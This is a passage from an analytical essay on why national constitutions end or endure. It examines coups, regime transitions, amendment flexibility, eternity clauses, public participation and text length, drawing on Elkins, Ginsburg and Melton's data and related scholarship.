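| Internal conflict | The highest score in the data, against the lowest | 45 | 6–355 |
| Ethnic division | A score of 1, against a score of 0 | 1.96 | 1.3–2.9 |

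A coup more than doubles the risk that a constitution will end, but most constitutions would still survive one. On average, 36 of every 1,000 constitutions end each year, which gives a constitution about a 10% chance of ending within three years. A coup multiplies the hazard by 2.21, raising that chance to about 22%. In a simpler version of the model, which includes only shocks, a coup multiplies the hazard by 3.37, raising the chance to about a third. The multiplier is lower when the model also accounts for the constitution's design and the country's characteristics, presumably because coups tend to happen where constitutions are short-lived anyway.

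These figures are consistent with the paper's statement that over half of constitutions survive major shocks, although the paper doesn't give survival rates by type of shock.

The ratios of 45 for internal conflict and 2.21 for coups aren't comparable, because the two variables are on different scales. The 2.21 compares having a coup with not having one. The conflict score combines assassinations, strikes, riots, revolutions and other events, and Elkins and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest. The ratio of 45 therefore compares the most violent case in the data with a completely quiet country. For a smaller difference in the score, the ratio is 45 raised to the power of that difference, so a country a tenth of the way up the scale has 45^0.1, or about 1.5 times, the risk of a quiet one.

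The same applies to ethnic division, measured as the chance that two people picked at random from a country belong to different ethnic groups. No country scores 1, because everyone in it would have to belong to a different group. A country that scores 0.5 higher than another has 1.4 times the risk. This moderate effect fits Weingast's argument that divided citizens find it hard to act together. The model measures wealth by energy use, and the richest country's risk is 0.04 times that of the poorest. The paper calls this effect slight, probably because nearly all countries are close to the bottom of the scale.

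Elkins and colleagues expected any change of leader to endanger a constitution, since a new leader may want new rules. They report that every shock except the worldwide number of new constitutions had an effect in the expected direction, but their table shows a ratio below 1 for ordinary changes of leader, which means a lower risk. The range just includes 1, so this could be chance. If the effect is real, it may be because a country where power changes hands lawfully has a constitution that people already obey.

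Missing data weaken all these estimates. When a country lacked a value for a variable in a given year, Elkins and colleagues used the average for that year. The model treats these averages as observed data, so the standard errors are too small and some results look more certain than they are. Elkins and colleagues advise caution about the marginal results. The ratios for coups and neighbouring constitutions are far enough from 1 that this is unlikely to matter, but the ratio for defeat in war is less secure.

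Timing is also a problem, and no method of filling gaps can solve it. A ruler who sees a coup coming may rewrite the constitution to prevent it. The data would then record a constitution ending without a shock, and the model would underestimate how much the threat of coups contributes. More basically, the model has no variable for whether the executive broke the rules or whether anyone resisted, so although it can show which conditions are dangerous, it can't confirm that constitutions end in the way the tree describes.

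Negretto's *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* (2012) covers a smaller and more uniform group of 46 Latin American constitutions that governed competitive elections between 1946 and 2008, of which 28 were replaced. Negretto counted a constitutional crisis when someone removed a president irregularly, or when the president or congress tried to cut short the other's term. In the five years after such a crisis, the risk of replacement was about 26 times as high as otherwise. With only 28 replacements, the estimate is very imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from 5 to 137 times. Even the low end is well above the worldwide ratio for coups. His measure includes clashes between president and congress that never became coups, and his sample excludes dictatorships, where one general can overthrow another without much need for a new constitution.

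Some of the risk that a constitution will end may come from long-standing features of its country. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) extended the model that Elkins and colleagues used and found that natural endowments, diversity and history affect the risk even after allowing for the constitution's design and current conditions. This supports the idea that the risk falls with age partly because constitutions in fragile countries end early.

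### Regime change is something else

Chile and the Dominican Republic show that constitutions and regimes can end separately, but the two often end together. Elkins and colleagues defined a regime transition as a move of three or more points on the democracy scale. About half of all constitutional replacements took effect within three years of a transition. Conversely, a replacement accompanied about half of transitions to democracy and a third of transitions to autocracy.

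Countries whose democracy scores have fluctuated more are also more likely to replace their constitutions, but the correlation is moderate, at 0.54. Brazil's constitutions coincide almost perfectly with the turning points in its democratic history. Colombia, however, went through several regime transitions under a single constitution.

Half of transitions to democracy come with a new constitution, although the model finds no clear effect of moving towards democracy on whether a constitution ends. Chance can't account for that share, because at the average death rate only about 10% of constitutions would end in any three-year period, and about 23% in a seven-year period centred on the transition.

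The ratio of 1.02 is close to 1 partly because it is for a one-point change. For a ten-point transition, the range in the table allows anything from a 17% fall in risk to a 79% rise. The model also holds constant coups and unrest, which often accompany a transition and may be what ends the constitution. Negretto also found no clear effect of regime transitions in Latin America after accounting for constitutional crises. The evidence therefore shows only that the separate effect of democratisation is hard to detect, not that democratisation is harmless to constitutions.

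### Broken, renegotiated or lost with the state

The decision tree describes constitutions that an executive breaks. Others end because the main political groups agree to replace them, or because the state is conquered, merged or dissolved.

Brazil in 1937 is a clear case of a ruler breaking the rules. The constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and more time in office. After only three years in force, the old constitution had few defenders. Venezuela in 1999 is another case, although the public was much more involved. Chávez called a constituent assembly on his own authority, set the rules for electing it and took part in the drafting, while the public sent in proposals. He also said Colombia's constitution of 1991 had given him the idea. The ratio for neighbouring constitutions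 is meant to measure this sort of influence.

Colombia's own replacement was different, and Negretto uses it to criticise the tree. Elkins and colleagues assume that politicians prefer to amend a constitution and replace it only when amending is too difficult. In 1990 the Liberal Party had just won the presidency and congress and had the votes to amend. The country elected a constituent assembly anyway, because the state's failure to contain violence had convinced citizens, the media and part of the political elite that the 1886 constitution no longer worked, and not because an executive needed a new one to escape a limit.

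The Articles of Confederation also fit the tree poorly. They created no separate executive who could overstep his powers, and they ended because the central government could not raise taxes or remove barriers to trade between the states. Elkins and colleagues discuss this case under "institutional crisis", but the crisis is hard to trace to an ambitious ruler.

A country can replace its constitution by agreement without a crisis, as Sweden did in 1974 and Switzerland and Finland did around the turn of the century. Sweden was already a counterexample when the political scientist Peter Russell wrote in 1993 that no liberal democracy had comprehensively changed its constitution except in a cataclysm such as war, revolution or imminent breakup. According to Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer, all three countries used procedures that the old constitution provided. Amendment is hardest to distinguish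 from replacement in peaceful cases like these. Under a strict reading of the Comparative Constitutions Project's rule, using those procedures would make the new texts amendments, yet the project's founders count Sweden's old constitution as having ended in 1974.

Agreement is also hard to reach. In 2025 a draft constitution failed in the Gambia's parliament, partly over presidential term limits, and Ecuador's voters rejected a proposal to elect a constituent assembly. Oancea writes that only a minority of large-scale attempts in the past decade have succeeded.

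Defeat in war ended Japan's constitution of 1889. Its replacement, written under foreign occupation in 1946, is still in force eighty years later. Elkins and colleagues expected constitutions written under occupation to be fragile, because the occupier who enforces them eventually leaves, but their model showed no clear effect of occupation in general.

Constitutions can also disappear with their states, as happened in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The 2007 count has no category for this, so it can't show how many ended this way.

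The table below sorts the four new constitutions and one suspension from the latest Comparative Constitutions Project update:

| Case | What happened | How the old order ended |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia 2022 | President Kais Saied, who had suspended parliament and was ruling by decree, put his own draft to a referendum | Broken by the ruler |
| Gabon 2024 | Army officers seized power in 2023 and held a referendum on a new constitution | Broken by new rulers |
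| Togo 2024 | Parliament ended direct presidential elections and moved power to a head of government without term limits | Probably broken by the ruler |
| Guinea 2025 | Army officers who seized power in 2021 held a referendum on a new constitution | Broken by new rulers |
| Syria 2025 | Armed groups that had overthrown the government annulled the constitution | Broken by new rulers, after a civil war |

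Togo is a doubtful case because its parliament voted for the change, which makes it look like an amendment. But the long-serving president, Faure Gnassingbé, took the new post, and his opponents had not agreed to the change. In Guinea the break came in 2021, earlier than the date suggests. President Alpha Condé had introduced a new constitution in 2020 that let him run for a third term, and the officers who overthrew him the next year dissolved it. In the terms of the tree, Condé chose replacement and was then punished, which also ended his constitution.

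Syria doesn't fit any category exactly, because the men who annulled its constitution had never governed under it and no foreign power conquered the country. Its case is closest to those of the other broken constitutions, since the new rulers set the old rules aside without following them. The interim declaration that Oancea describes provides for a five-year transition, during which Syria is supposed to write a permanent constitution. None of the five cases was an agreed new start.

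No study appears to have counted what share of all constitutions ended in each of these ways. *Replacing Constitutions in Democratic Regimes* (Negretto 2020) covers every new constitution adopted by a democracy between 1900 and 2015, but it examines their effects on democracy. Two other figures allow rough estimates.

The 2007 paper identifies 89 foreign occupations, of which 42 were associated with a new constitution. If each of those 42 occupations ended an older constitution, occupation accounts for about 7% of the 600 endings in the data.

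The nearest thing to a count of agreed replacements comes from Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer. Of 131 constitutions that democracies adopted or mostly lived under, 71 (54%) came from a body in which at least two political groups had to cooperate. The share for all constitutions would be much lower, because the database leaves out those written and used mainly under dictatorship. If three-quarters of the roughly 900 constitutions written since 1789 date from 1923 to 2014, countries adopted at least 675 in that period, and the 71 would be about a tenth of them. Some of the 71 were the first constitutions of new states and replaced nothing.

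Rulers who broke the rules are probably the largest group among the remaining cases, which also include countries that became independent and states that merged or split. Until someone sorts the several hundred cases, the claim that executives end most constitutions is plausible but unproven.

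## Ease of amendment and survival

The decision tree implies that an executive who can amend a constitution has less reason to replace it. The 2007 model by Elkins and colleagues supports this strongly. Ease of amendment and judicial review were the two most influential variables in it. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting until age fifty, and one that was a standard deviation harder had a 13% chance. (A standard deviation measures how far cases typically lie from the average.)

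This finding is the most directly relevant to plans to enforce a constitution permanently. The makers of rigid constitutions presumably wanted to keep them unchanged, but according to these figures, those constitutions ended soonest.

### What 70% and 13% mean

Under the constant-hazard formula, the yearly hazard is −ln(S)/50, where S is the share of constitutions that last fifty years. This is 0.357/50, or about 0.7% a year, for the easily amended constitution and 2.04/50, or about 4.1%, for the rigid one, nearly six times as much.

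| | Hard to amend | Average | Easy to amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of an amendment in a year | 1% | about 10% | 18% |
| Chance of reaching age fifty | 13% | 43% | 70% |
| Implied yearly hazard | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Median lifespan at that hazard | 17 years | 41 years | 97 years |

The amendment rates in the outer columns are the labels on the two survival curves in the paper's chart. The middle column is an interpolation based on the model's assumption that each step towards easier amendment cuts the risk by the same proportion. The hazards are averages over fifty years. In the model, the risk starts above the average and falls below it as a constitution ages.

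The middle column also shows why the 70% shouldn't be taken literally. It implies that 43% of constitutions with average amendment rules last fifty years, but only about 19% of all constitutions did. This is probably because the curves describe constitutions in typical conditions, as the hazard curve in the 2009 book may also do. The gap between 70% and 13% is more reliable than either figure.

The paper also reports a hazard ratio of 0.05 for ease of amendment. Elkins and colleagues rescaled ease to run from 0 for the hardest rules in the data to 1 for the easiest, so a constitution at the easy end has a twentieth of the risk of one at the hard end. Most constitutions lie between these extremes. The two constitutions in the table are about 58% of the scale apart, because 0.05^0.58 is roughly 0.7 divided by 4.1.

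### How Elkins and colleagues measured ease

Elkins and colleagues rejected the obvious measure, how often a country amends its constitution, because the pressures that produce amendments also produce replacements. A country in political upheaval may amend its constitution three times and then discard it. By that measure, the constitution would look flexible and short-lived, even if its amendment rule was strict and had nothing to do with its end.

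Scoring the written rules avoids this problem, but it is hard to say which rules are stricter. Bulgaria requires three-quarters of a single chamber to approve an amendment, while Denmark requires simple majorities in three separate bodies. Tsebelis, in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, found that drafters tend to require larger majorities when fewer bodies must approve. Of the democracies that require the approval of one body, 89% require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 52% of those that require the approval of three.

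Scholars therefore disagree about how to rank constitutions by difficulty of amendment. Tsebelis's index correlates at 0.78 with one earlier index but at only 0.09 with another.

Elkins and colleagues let the data decide how much each rule matters. They took every country in every year and recorded whether it passed an amendment. They then fitted a model of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·(amendment rules) + c·(other conditions)

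where *p* is the chance of an amendment that year. The amendment rules included the number of actors involved, the majority needed in the legislature and the roles of different bodies. The other conditions included everything in their main model of constitutional survival, such as coups, wealth and ethnic division. Finally, they set the other conditions to their averages and calculated *p* again for each constitution. Two constitutions with the same rules now get the same score, even if one belongs to a peaceful country and the other to a country in turmoil.

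This is a sensible solution, but it doesn't remove every source of bias, because countries choose their own amendment rules. If politicians who are used to compromise tend to choose a particular kind of rule, and also amend often and keep their constitutions, the estimated effect of the rule will include the effect of compromise. Controlling for wealth and democracy removes only part of this bias.

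The method also assumes that rules affect survival only by making amendment easier or harder. A rule that requires a referendum might also affect survival by making citizens feel that the constitution belongs to them.

The result is also less precise than it looks. The paper reports a standard error of 0.00 for the 0.05, but the measure of ease is itself an estimate. According to a footnote, the standard errors should reflect this, though there is no straightforward way to make them do so.

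### Survival by definition

Part of the finding follows from counting a constitution as dead when it is replaced but not when it is amended. If South Korea's amendment rule had been stricter, its leaders might have overhauled the constitution by replacing it, and the data would have shown several deaths instead of amendments. Easy amendment will therefore lengthen recorded lifespans even if it has no effect on how much of a constitution changes.

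A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The correlation between successive texts is 0.98 after a year with amendments. At an 18% chance of amendment a year, the easily amended constitution would be amended in about nine years out of fifty. If the changes accumulate independently, its final text would correlate with the original at about 0.98^9, or 0.83, compared with 0.53 after a single replacement.

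The rigid constitution has a hazard of 4.1%. If its successors are just as rigid, the country will replace its constitution about twice in fifty years, which leaves a correlation of about 0.53², or 0.28. On these figures, a country that amends easily keeps much more of its original text than one that makes amendment hard.

However, the calculation gives all 92 coded attributes equal weight. An amendment that abolishes presidential term limits may change only one of them and still undo the bargain that mattered most to the founders.

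### Whether the written rule matters

The claim that flexible amendment rules help constitutions last longer assumes that such rules make amendment easier in practice, and that being able to amend a constitution prevents its replacement. Most of the later dispute is about the first assumption.

Ginsburg and Melton, who wrote the earlier paper with a third author, came to doubt it. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they examined what predicts how often countries amend their constitutions. The amendment rate under a country's previous constitution was a better predictor than its current amendment rule. They took this rate as a measure of "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. Their analysis covered 790 constitutions, and as Tsebelis notes, no feature of the rules had a statistically significant effect. For some features,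 stricter rules were associated with more amendments, not fewer.

If they are right, advice to constitution-makers based on the 2007 result is shaky. Flexibility might still prolong a constitution's life, but it would depend on habits the country already had, so drafters could not create it by writing an easy amendment rule. The 2007 measure of ease would then partly measure which countries have those habits. The 2007 paper doesn't report which rules came out as easy in its first model, so readers can't check whether strict-looking rules got high scores.

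The measure of culture also has problems. Contiades and Fotiadou object in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that an amendment rate reflects party politics and much else besides culture, so it can't be used to measure culture alone. Ginsburg and Melton gave every country's first constitution a score of zero, which treats a new state as though it had a history of never amending. Many countries also carry their old amendment rule over into a new constitution. In those cases the earlier amendment rate already reflects the rule, so some of the effect credited to culture would belong to the rule.

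Contiades and Fotiadou nevertheless agree that the written rule only partly determines how hard a constitution is to amend. In Greece, two successive parliaments have to approve an amendment, with a general election in between. The designers meant the election to give voters a say, but in practice Greeks vote on the parties' general programmes and amendments hardly feature. The main obstacle is distrust between the parties, and the requirement for large majorities makes that distrust harder to overcome. The same rule might cause little difficulty in a country whose parties cooperate.

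Tsebelis defends the importance of amendment rules, but claims only that flexible rules are necessary for frequent amendment, not that they are sufficient. Strict rules prevent frequent amendment, but politicians who can easily amend their constitution may be happy with it as it is.

This predicts that countries with strict rules will all have low amendment rates, while those with lenient rules will vary widely. An ordinary regression estimates only differences in averages and may miss this pattern, so Tsebelis used a model that estimates both the average rate and the spread around it, and applied it to 103 democracies. He also asked experts on each country to grade its amendments by importance.

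The averages differed as he expected. On his index, where most countries fall between about 0.5 and 1.5, the model predicts amendments in 37% of years at the lenient end and 7% at the strict end. For important amendments, the figures are 18% and 3%. The spread also narrowed as rules became stricter, but this was clear only for important amendments, which could take the place of a new constitution. For all amendments together, the narrowing could be due to chance.

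Tsebelis's results make the first link more believable. They can't support the second, because his sample includes only constitutions in force in 2013 and so leaves out any that had already ended because nobody could amend them.

The second link also doesn't depend much on how often a country usually amends its constitution. Hugo Chávez turned to replacing Venezuela's constitution because opposition in the legislature blocked the normal amendment process. An amendment rule could matter a great deal at a moment like that and still barely affect the average amendment rate over decades. This is a reason to think Ginsburg and Melton's result, even if correct, doesn't refute the 2007 finding about survival.

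Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, question the assumption that constitutions are meant to be hard to change. They found that most democratic constitutions today are often revised and are poorly suited to entrenching their contents. In the regions they studied, constitution-makers deliberately moved away from entrenchment. These constitution-makers wrote detailed instructions and kept updating them to leave judges and officials less discretion.

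We would see this if rigid constitutions had died out and flexible ones had survived, but also if drafters had changed their preferences, which is closer to the history that Versteeg and Zackin tell. Their findings are therefore compatible with the claim that flexibility helps constitutions last, but add little evidence for it. They do show that frequent amendment is normal in democracies and need not mean that a constitution is failing.

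The evidence favours some causal effect of flexibility, because the association is large and has a believable mechanism. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a sixfold difference in risk probably also partly reflects whether a country's politicians can agree on changes.

### When amendment becomes too easy

A constitution that a legislature can change as easily as a statute does not constrain that legislature, because a majority that wants to pass an unconstitutional bill can amend the constitution first. Such a constitution may last a very long time, because nobody ever needs to get rid of it.

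The 2007 model could not have detected a point at which further flexibility stops helping, because it uses a single hazard ratio for the whole scale. Its estimated risk would fall steadily toward the easy end even if the true risk were lowest for moderately flexible constitutions. More importantly, the model measures how long the document survives, and a document can survive after the limits in it are gone.

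Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia all obtained amendments that lifted limits on their terms, and all three constitutions survived. Amending Brazil's requires two consecutive votes of three-fifths of legislators, which Elkins and colleagues describe as only slightly stricter than the simple majority needed for legislation. They count these cases as successful adaptation, but someone who wanted the term limits to hold would count them as failures.

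Elkins and colleagues argue that the best level of flexibility varies between countries, and they don't recommend the maximum. The best level depends on how quickly technology and other circumstances change, how responsive the political institutions are, and how much legitimacy the constitution had at the start. A rigid constitution that suits its society can do well while conditions are stable but badly once they start to change quickly.

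Tsebelis describes the opposite danger, that where amendment rules are weak, politicians will put constitutional revision on the agenda whenever they dislike the rules. But this isn't inevitable. Britain has no special procedure for constitutional change, yet its politicians restrain themselves in constitutional matters, as Contiades and Fotiadou point out. Habit limits constitutional change there, as entrenchment does elsewhere. A country without that habit can't acquire it by copying Britain's lack of formal rules.

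### Norway and the United States

The two oldest constitutions still in force have very different amendment rules. In Norway, one parliament proposes an amendment, and a parliament elected later can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states.

Norway's amendment procedure is slow but requires few separate bodies to agree. According to Ginsburg and Melton, the country had made 316 amendments by 2014, in 67 different years. That is about one year in three, well above the 18% for the easily amended constitution in the 2007 model.

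The changes to Norway's constitution were large in total. In 1814 only property holders and civil servants could vote. Amendments extended the vote to taxpayers in 1884, nearly all men over 25 in 1898, taxpaying women in 1907 and the remaining women in 1913. Others admitted Jews to the country in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956, recognised the language and culture of the indigenous Sami in 1988, and separated church and state more firmly in 2012. Norway also changed gradually from a monarchy with a powerful king into a parliamentary democracy under the same constitution.

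Ginsburg and Melton call flexibility perhaps the key variable in the survival of Norway's constitution, yet in the same month they published an article doubting whether amendment rules matter. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Norway's history fits Tsebelis's account. Norway's amendment rule has made amendments possible since 1814, but they were rare until about 1850 and frequent afterwards, so their timing depended on something other than the rule.

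The procedure also came close to failing. From 1874, parliament repeatedly passed an amendment to make the king's ministers answerable to it, and the king vetoed it each time. The constitution didn't specify whether he had an absolute veto over amendments. Parliament impeached the ministers for failing to advise the king against acting unconstitutionally, and he eventually gave way. If he had refused, the constitution might have failed despite its flexible amendment rule.

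Norway's constitution had another narrow escape in 1940, when the German occupiers demanded that King Haakon VII recognise a puppet government under Vidkun Quisling and he said he would rather resign. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that if he had agreed, Norway might have come under pressure to replace its constitution after the war. The amendment rule played no part in his decision. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* reports that Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published the paper, which is a reason for some caution about the praise for Norway.

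The United States is an exception to the general pattern. Ginsburg and Melton compare its constitution to Jeanne Calment, the oldest person on record, who smoked until she was 117. The constitution's survival doesn't show that rigidity is safe, just as her long life doesn't show that smoking is healthy. The Articles of Confederation were even more rigid, and *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the country never amended them before replacing them.

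Ginsburg and Melton attribute the American constitution's survival to its courts, which have updated its meaning without changing its words. According to the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, for example, the courts of the 1930s used reinterpretation to make much of the change that other countries might have made by amendment. Ginsburg and Melton don't recommend this route to other countries, since most lack courts that are able and willing to do this.

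Relying on courts can also make a constitution rigid in a new way, which *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) calls "second-order unamendability". When nobody can amend the text, judges have to adapt it, and their rulings take on much of its authority. Those rulings then become hard to change too, because a court that overturns many of its own precedents will appear to be ignoring the law. The article suggests that judges should interpret unamendable texts cautiously, staying close to the status quo. This would slow the build-up of fixed rulings but also reduce the adaptation that had kept the constitution workable.

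Two constitutions are too few to show how much flexibility matters, particularly when scholars single them out because they survived. But the American case shows that a constitution with a strict amendment rule can last if it has some other way to change.

### Unamendable clauses

Some constitutions go further than a strict amendment procedure and forbid certain amendments altogether. An unamendable clause, often called an eternity clause, may protect a form of government, a set of rights or some other provision. Norway's constitution had an early version, which allowed no amendment that contradicted its principles or altered its "spirit". Germany's postwar constitution, the Basic Law, revived the idea. Some eternity clauses serve less high-minded purposes, such as protecting the immunity provisions in Fiji's 2013 constitution.

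Unamendable clauses have become much more common. Roznai, in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, found them in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. In several countries, including Turkey, Brazil and the Czech Republic, courts can strike down an amendment that violates protected principles, even if the legislature followed the correct procedure.

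Most unamendable clauses are weaker than they appear. Suppose Article 1 establishes a republic and Article 100 forbids amending Article 1. If nothing protects Article 100, a legislature can repeal it by an ordinary amendment and then change Article 1. Roznai (2014) reports that most of the world's unamendable provisions have this gap, so they can be amended in practice. Rodean (2021), reviewing Roznai's later book, summarises his view of such clauses as "neither eternal nor unchangeable". Drafters can close the gap by making Article 100 unamendable too, or a court can rule that the two-step method is an evasion.

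Closing the gap doesn't prevent replacement, which by definition doesn't follow the old constitution's procedure. If the theory behind the decision tree is right, closing the gap could even encourage replacement by removing the alternative.

The 2007 finding doesn't test this directly, because it concerns the general amendment procedure, and most eternity clauses cover only a few subjects. A country can make nearly everything easy to amend and still forbid a handful of changes. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, recommend a less absolute version, with most provisions fairly easy to change and a core that is harder to change. The combination can last, since Norway's constitution has been amended frequently while protecting its basic principles for more than two centuries.

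Nobody seems to have compared the lifespans of constitutions with and without unamendable clauses. A simple comparison would mislead, because many constitutions with these clauses are recent and still in force. A better one would adjust for censoring, as general estimates of lifespan do, and for the possibility that drafters add these clauses when they already fear for the constitution's future.

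Individual cases give mixed evidence. Norway's and Germany's constitutions are still in force. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 forbade any amendment until 1838, but the country had replaced it by 1831. The Fundamental Constitutions of the colony of Carolina did not last either. The philosopher John Locke wrote them in 1669 to be unamendable and to last for all time, as the legal scholar Richard Albert recounts in *Made to Be Broken*, an interview with Leviton.

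Tunisia's 2014 constitution contained several unamendable provisions, but President Kais Saied replaced the whole document in 2022.

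## Public participation, detailed texts and constitutional courts

Tunisia's 2014 constitution had in its favour both its unamendable provisions and the participation of rival political groups in writing it. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) associate long life with such inclusion, flexibility and specificity. Specificity means how many subjects a constitution covers and in how much detail. In their 2007 model, constitutions also lasted longer if they let courts review laws. Inclusion, detail and court power are all hard to measure, so the evidence on them is less certain than the size of the estimates suggests.

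### Participation

A self-enforcing constitution needs people who know its rules and will defend them. Elkins and colleagues argue that people are more willing to defend rules they consider legitimate, and that a constitution gains legitimacy when the public, or representatives of all the important groups, help to write and approve it. Their model case is Brazil's 1988 constitution, for which citizens sent in proposals during the drafting, and the result was unwieldy but respected. Burma in 2007 was at the other extreme. Its military government had picked the drafters, put them in a remote location and left out the party that had won 80% of the seats at the last election.

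Elkins and his co-authors estimated in their 2009 book that the least inclusive constitutions have a life expectancy of 14 years and the most inclusive 69. If the risk of ending were the same every year, the most inclusive would face about a fifth of the yearly risk that the least inclusive do. They found a much smaller gap between political systems, with a life expectancy of 21 years in democracies and 15 under authoritarian rule.

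The main doubt about the 69-year figure is that the book has no direct measure of who took part. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, point out that the book relies on two proxies: whether a foreign power occupied the country during the drafting, and whether the country was democratising then. A text that a few party leaders negotiated in private could therefore count as inclusive if the country was leaving dictatorship. In the 2007 model, occupation made no clear difference. Each point of movement towards democracy around the time of adoption lowered the risk by about 4%, but the uncertainty range for that estimate extends almost to zero effect.

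The 2007 model also has a more direct measure, which is whether the constitution's own instructions call for a referendum or an elected convention to ratify it. Elkins and colleagues expected ratification to matter more in democracies, because a dictator's referendum is often only for show. They let its effect vary with the country's Polity score, a widely used rating of how democratic a government is. If *d* is the score, the hazard ratio for public ratification is

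1.41 × 0.91^*d*

At a score of zero, publicly ratified constitutions are 41% more likely than others to end in a given year, a ratio of 1.41. Each additional point multiplies that ratio by 0.91, so ratification makes no difference at a score of about 3.6 (*d* = ln(1.41) / −ln(0.91)).

A Polity score of 3.6 indicates a weak democracy on the usual scale of −10 to +10, but a dictatorship on a scale of 0 to 20. The table uses the 0–20 scale, as does the description of the model's variables, although one of the paper's charts uses −10 to +10.

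| Score, 0 to 20 | Same score, −10 to +10 | Hazard ratio for public ratification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 1.41 |
| 3.6 | −6.4 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 16 | +6, a common threshold for democracy | 0.31 |
| 20 | +10 | 0.21 |

On these figures, ratification is associated with longer-lasting constitutions everywhere except in the harshest dictatorships. Elkins and colleagues instead write that ratification helps in democracies but not in autocracies. Their summary would fit better if the model had actually used the −10 to +10 scale. The break-even score would then be +3.6, which is the score of a weakly democratic country, and the ratio in the most democratic countries would be 0.55 instead of 0.21.

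On either scale, ratification looks better in more democratic countries, but even that is uncertain because the rough 95% range for the 0.91 is 0.82 to 1.01.

The political scientist Donald Horowitz later objected that there was "not even a scintilla of evidence" that popular participation makes constitutions more durable or more democratic. Eisenstadt and colleagues looked for evidence of an effect on democracy, but not on durability. They rated how open the drafting, debate and ratification had been for 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They called a stage "decreed" if the executive or ruling party controlled it and "polyarchic" if the public had real influence, with a mixed category in between. They compared Polity scores over the following decade, controlling for earlier levels of democracy, wealth, ethnic division and foreign aid, among other factors.

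| Stage | Gain in years 1–3 | Gain in years 4–6 | Gain in years 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2.24 | 3.24 | 2.69 |
| Debate | 1.11 | 0.37 | 1.21 |
| Ratification | −0.31 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

The gains are measured in Polity points. Eisenstadt and colleagues describe 2.24 points as the effect of moving all the way from decreed to polyarchic drafting. That move should take two steps on their three-level scale, so the full effect may be twice as large.

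Only the drafting gains are clearly above zero. By years eight to ten, even that gain is doubtful on the Polity scale, though it still appears on a second democracy index. Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that a referendum at the end can't make up for closed drafting at the start. This goes further than the evidence, because the estimates for debate and ratification are so imprecise that part of the gap between stages could be chance. Only 17 of the constitutions had polyarchic drafting.

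A country that lets citizens help write its constitution may already have been on its way to democracy. To account for this, Eisenstadt and colleagues used the number of major strikes in the preceding three years to predict how open the process would be, and got similar results. The method works only if strikes affect later democracy solely through the making of the constitution. That is hard to believe, since a strong labour movement can go on pressing a government for years.

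Two of the three scholars have since narrowed the claim. In *Being There Is Half the Battle*, Eisenstadt and Maboudi (2019) considered both the number of people who took part in making 195 constitutions and the range of organised groups that did, and found that the range of groups was what mattered. Iceland and Egypt consulted thousands of people through social media, but Iceland never ratified its draft and Egypt's 2012 constitution lasted about six months. Tunisia in 2014 and Colombia in 1991 involved fewer ordinary citizens but more of the competing groups, and both became more democratic.

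The democratic gains that Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer found also came from agreement among rival elites, not from direct popular involvement. Schnelle (2026) finds that cooperation across parties, not mass participation, makes governments more likely to respect the rights in a new constitution.

None of this later work measures lifespan, so Horowitz's doubt about durability still stands. Colombia's constitution is now 35 years old, but Tunisia's lasted only eight. The best guess is that a constitution gains some protection if the groups strong enough to overthrow it helped write it, and that consulting large numbers of people adds little unless those groups are also involved. A country shouldn't expect to get the 69 years by holding a more open process.

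### Detailed texts

Elkins and colleagues found that longer constitutions tended to last longer. The hazard ratio for length, measured in words, is 0.26 from the shortest constitution to the longest, with a rough 95% range of 0.09 to 0.75. They had originally expected the opposite, reasoning that an executive is more likely to come into conflict with a specific commitment than with a broad principle. Work on American states by the economists Berkowitz and Clay had also suggested that long constitutions would be replaced sooner.

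If the scale runs from Bhutan's 165 words to India's 115,325, each extra 10,000 words lowers a constitution's yearly risk of ending by about 11%. Brazil's constitution had 41,404 words when it was adopted, and by this estimate it would face about 30% less risk than the American one, which the paper puts at 10,165 words. Thailand's 1997 constitution was about as long as Brazil's, but a coup ended it after nine years.

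By 2009, Elkins and his co-authors had made detail part of their theory. *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (*Wayne Law Review*, 2014) summarises their reasoning that inclusion, flexibility and specificity reinforce one another and together give important groups a stake in the constitution's survival. For example, a trade union that has won a clause on collective bargaining has a reason to defend the whole document. The coordination argument also suggests that precise rules help by making violations easier to recognise. But word count is a poor measure of precision, because a constitution can be long while covering many subjects vaguely.

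Evidence from Latin America gives some support to the idea of a stake. In *A Constitution I Am Used To?*, Couto, Lopes and Albala (2025) studied 17 countries to find combinations of conditions under which countries kept their constitutions after becoming democratic. They found four, and the number of rights in the text featured prominently in them. Only four of the countries had replaced their constitutions under the study's definition, so there were few failures to compare with the survivors.

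A constitution may also be long because it has survived, since amendments tend to add text. The paper counts India's words with amendments and Brazil's without them, and doesn't specify which kind of count the model used. If the model used amended texts, some of the apparent benefit of length is an effect of age.

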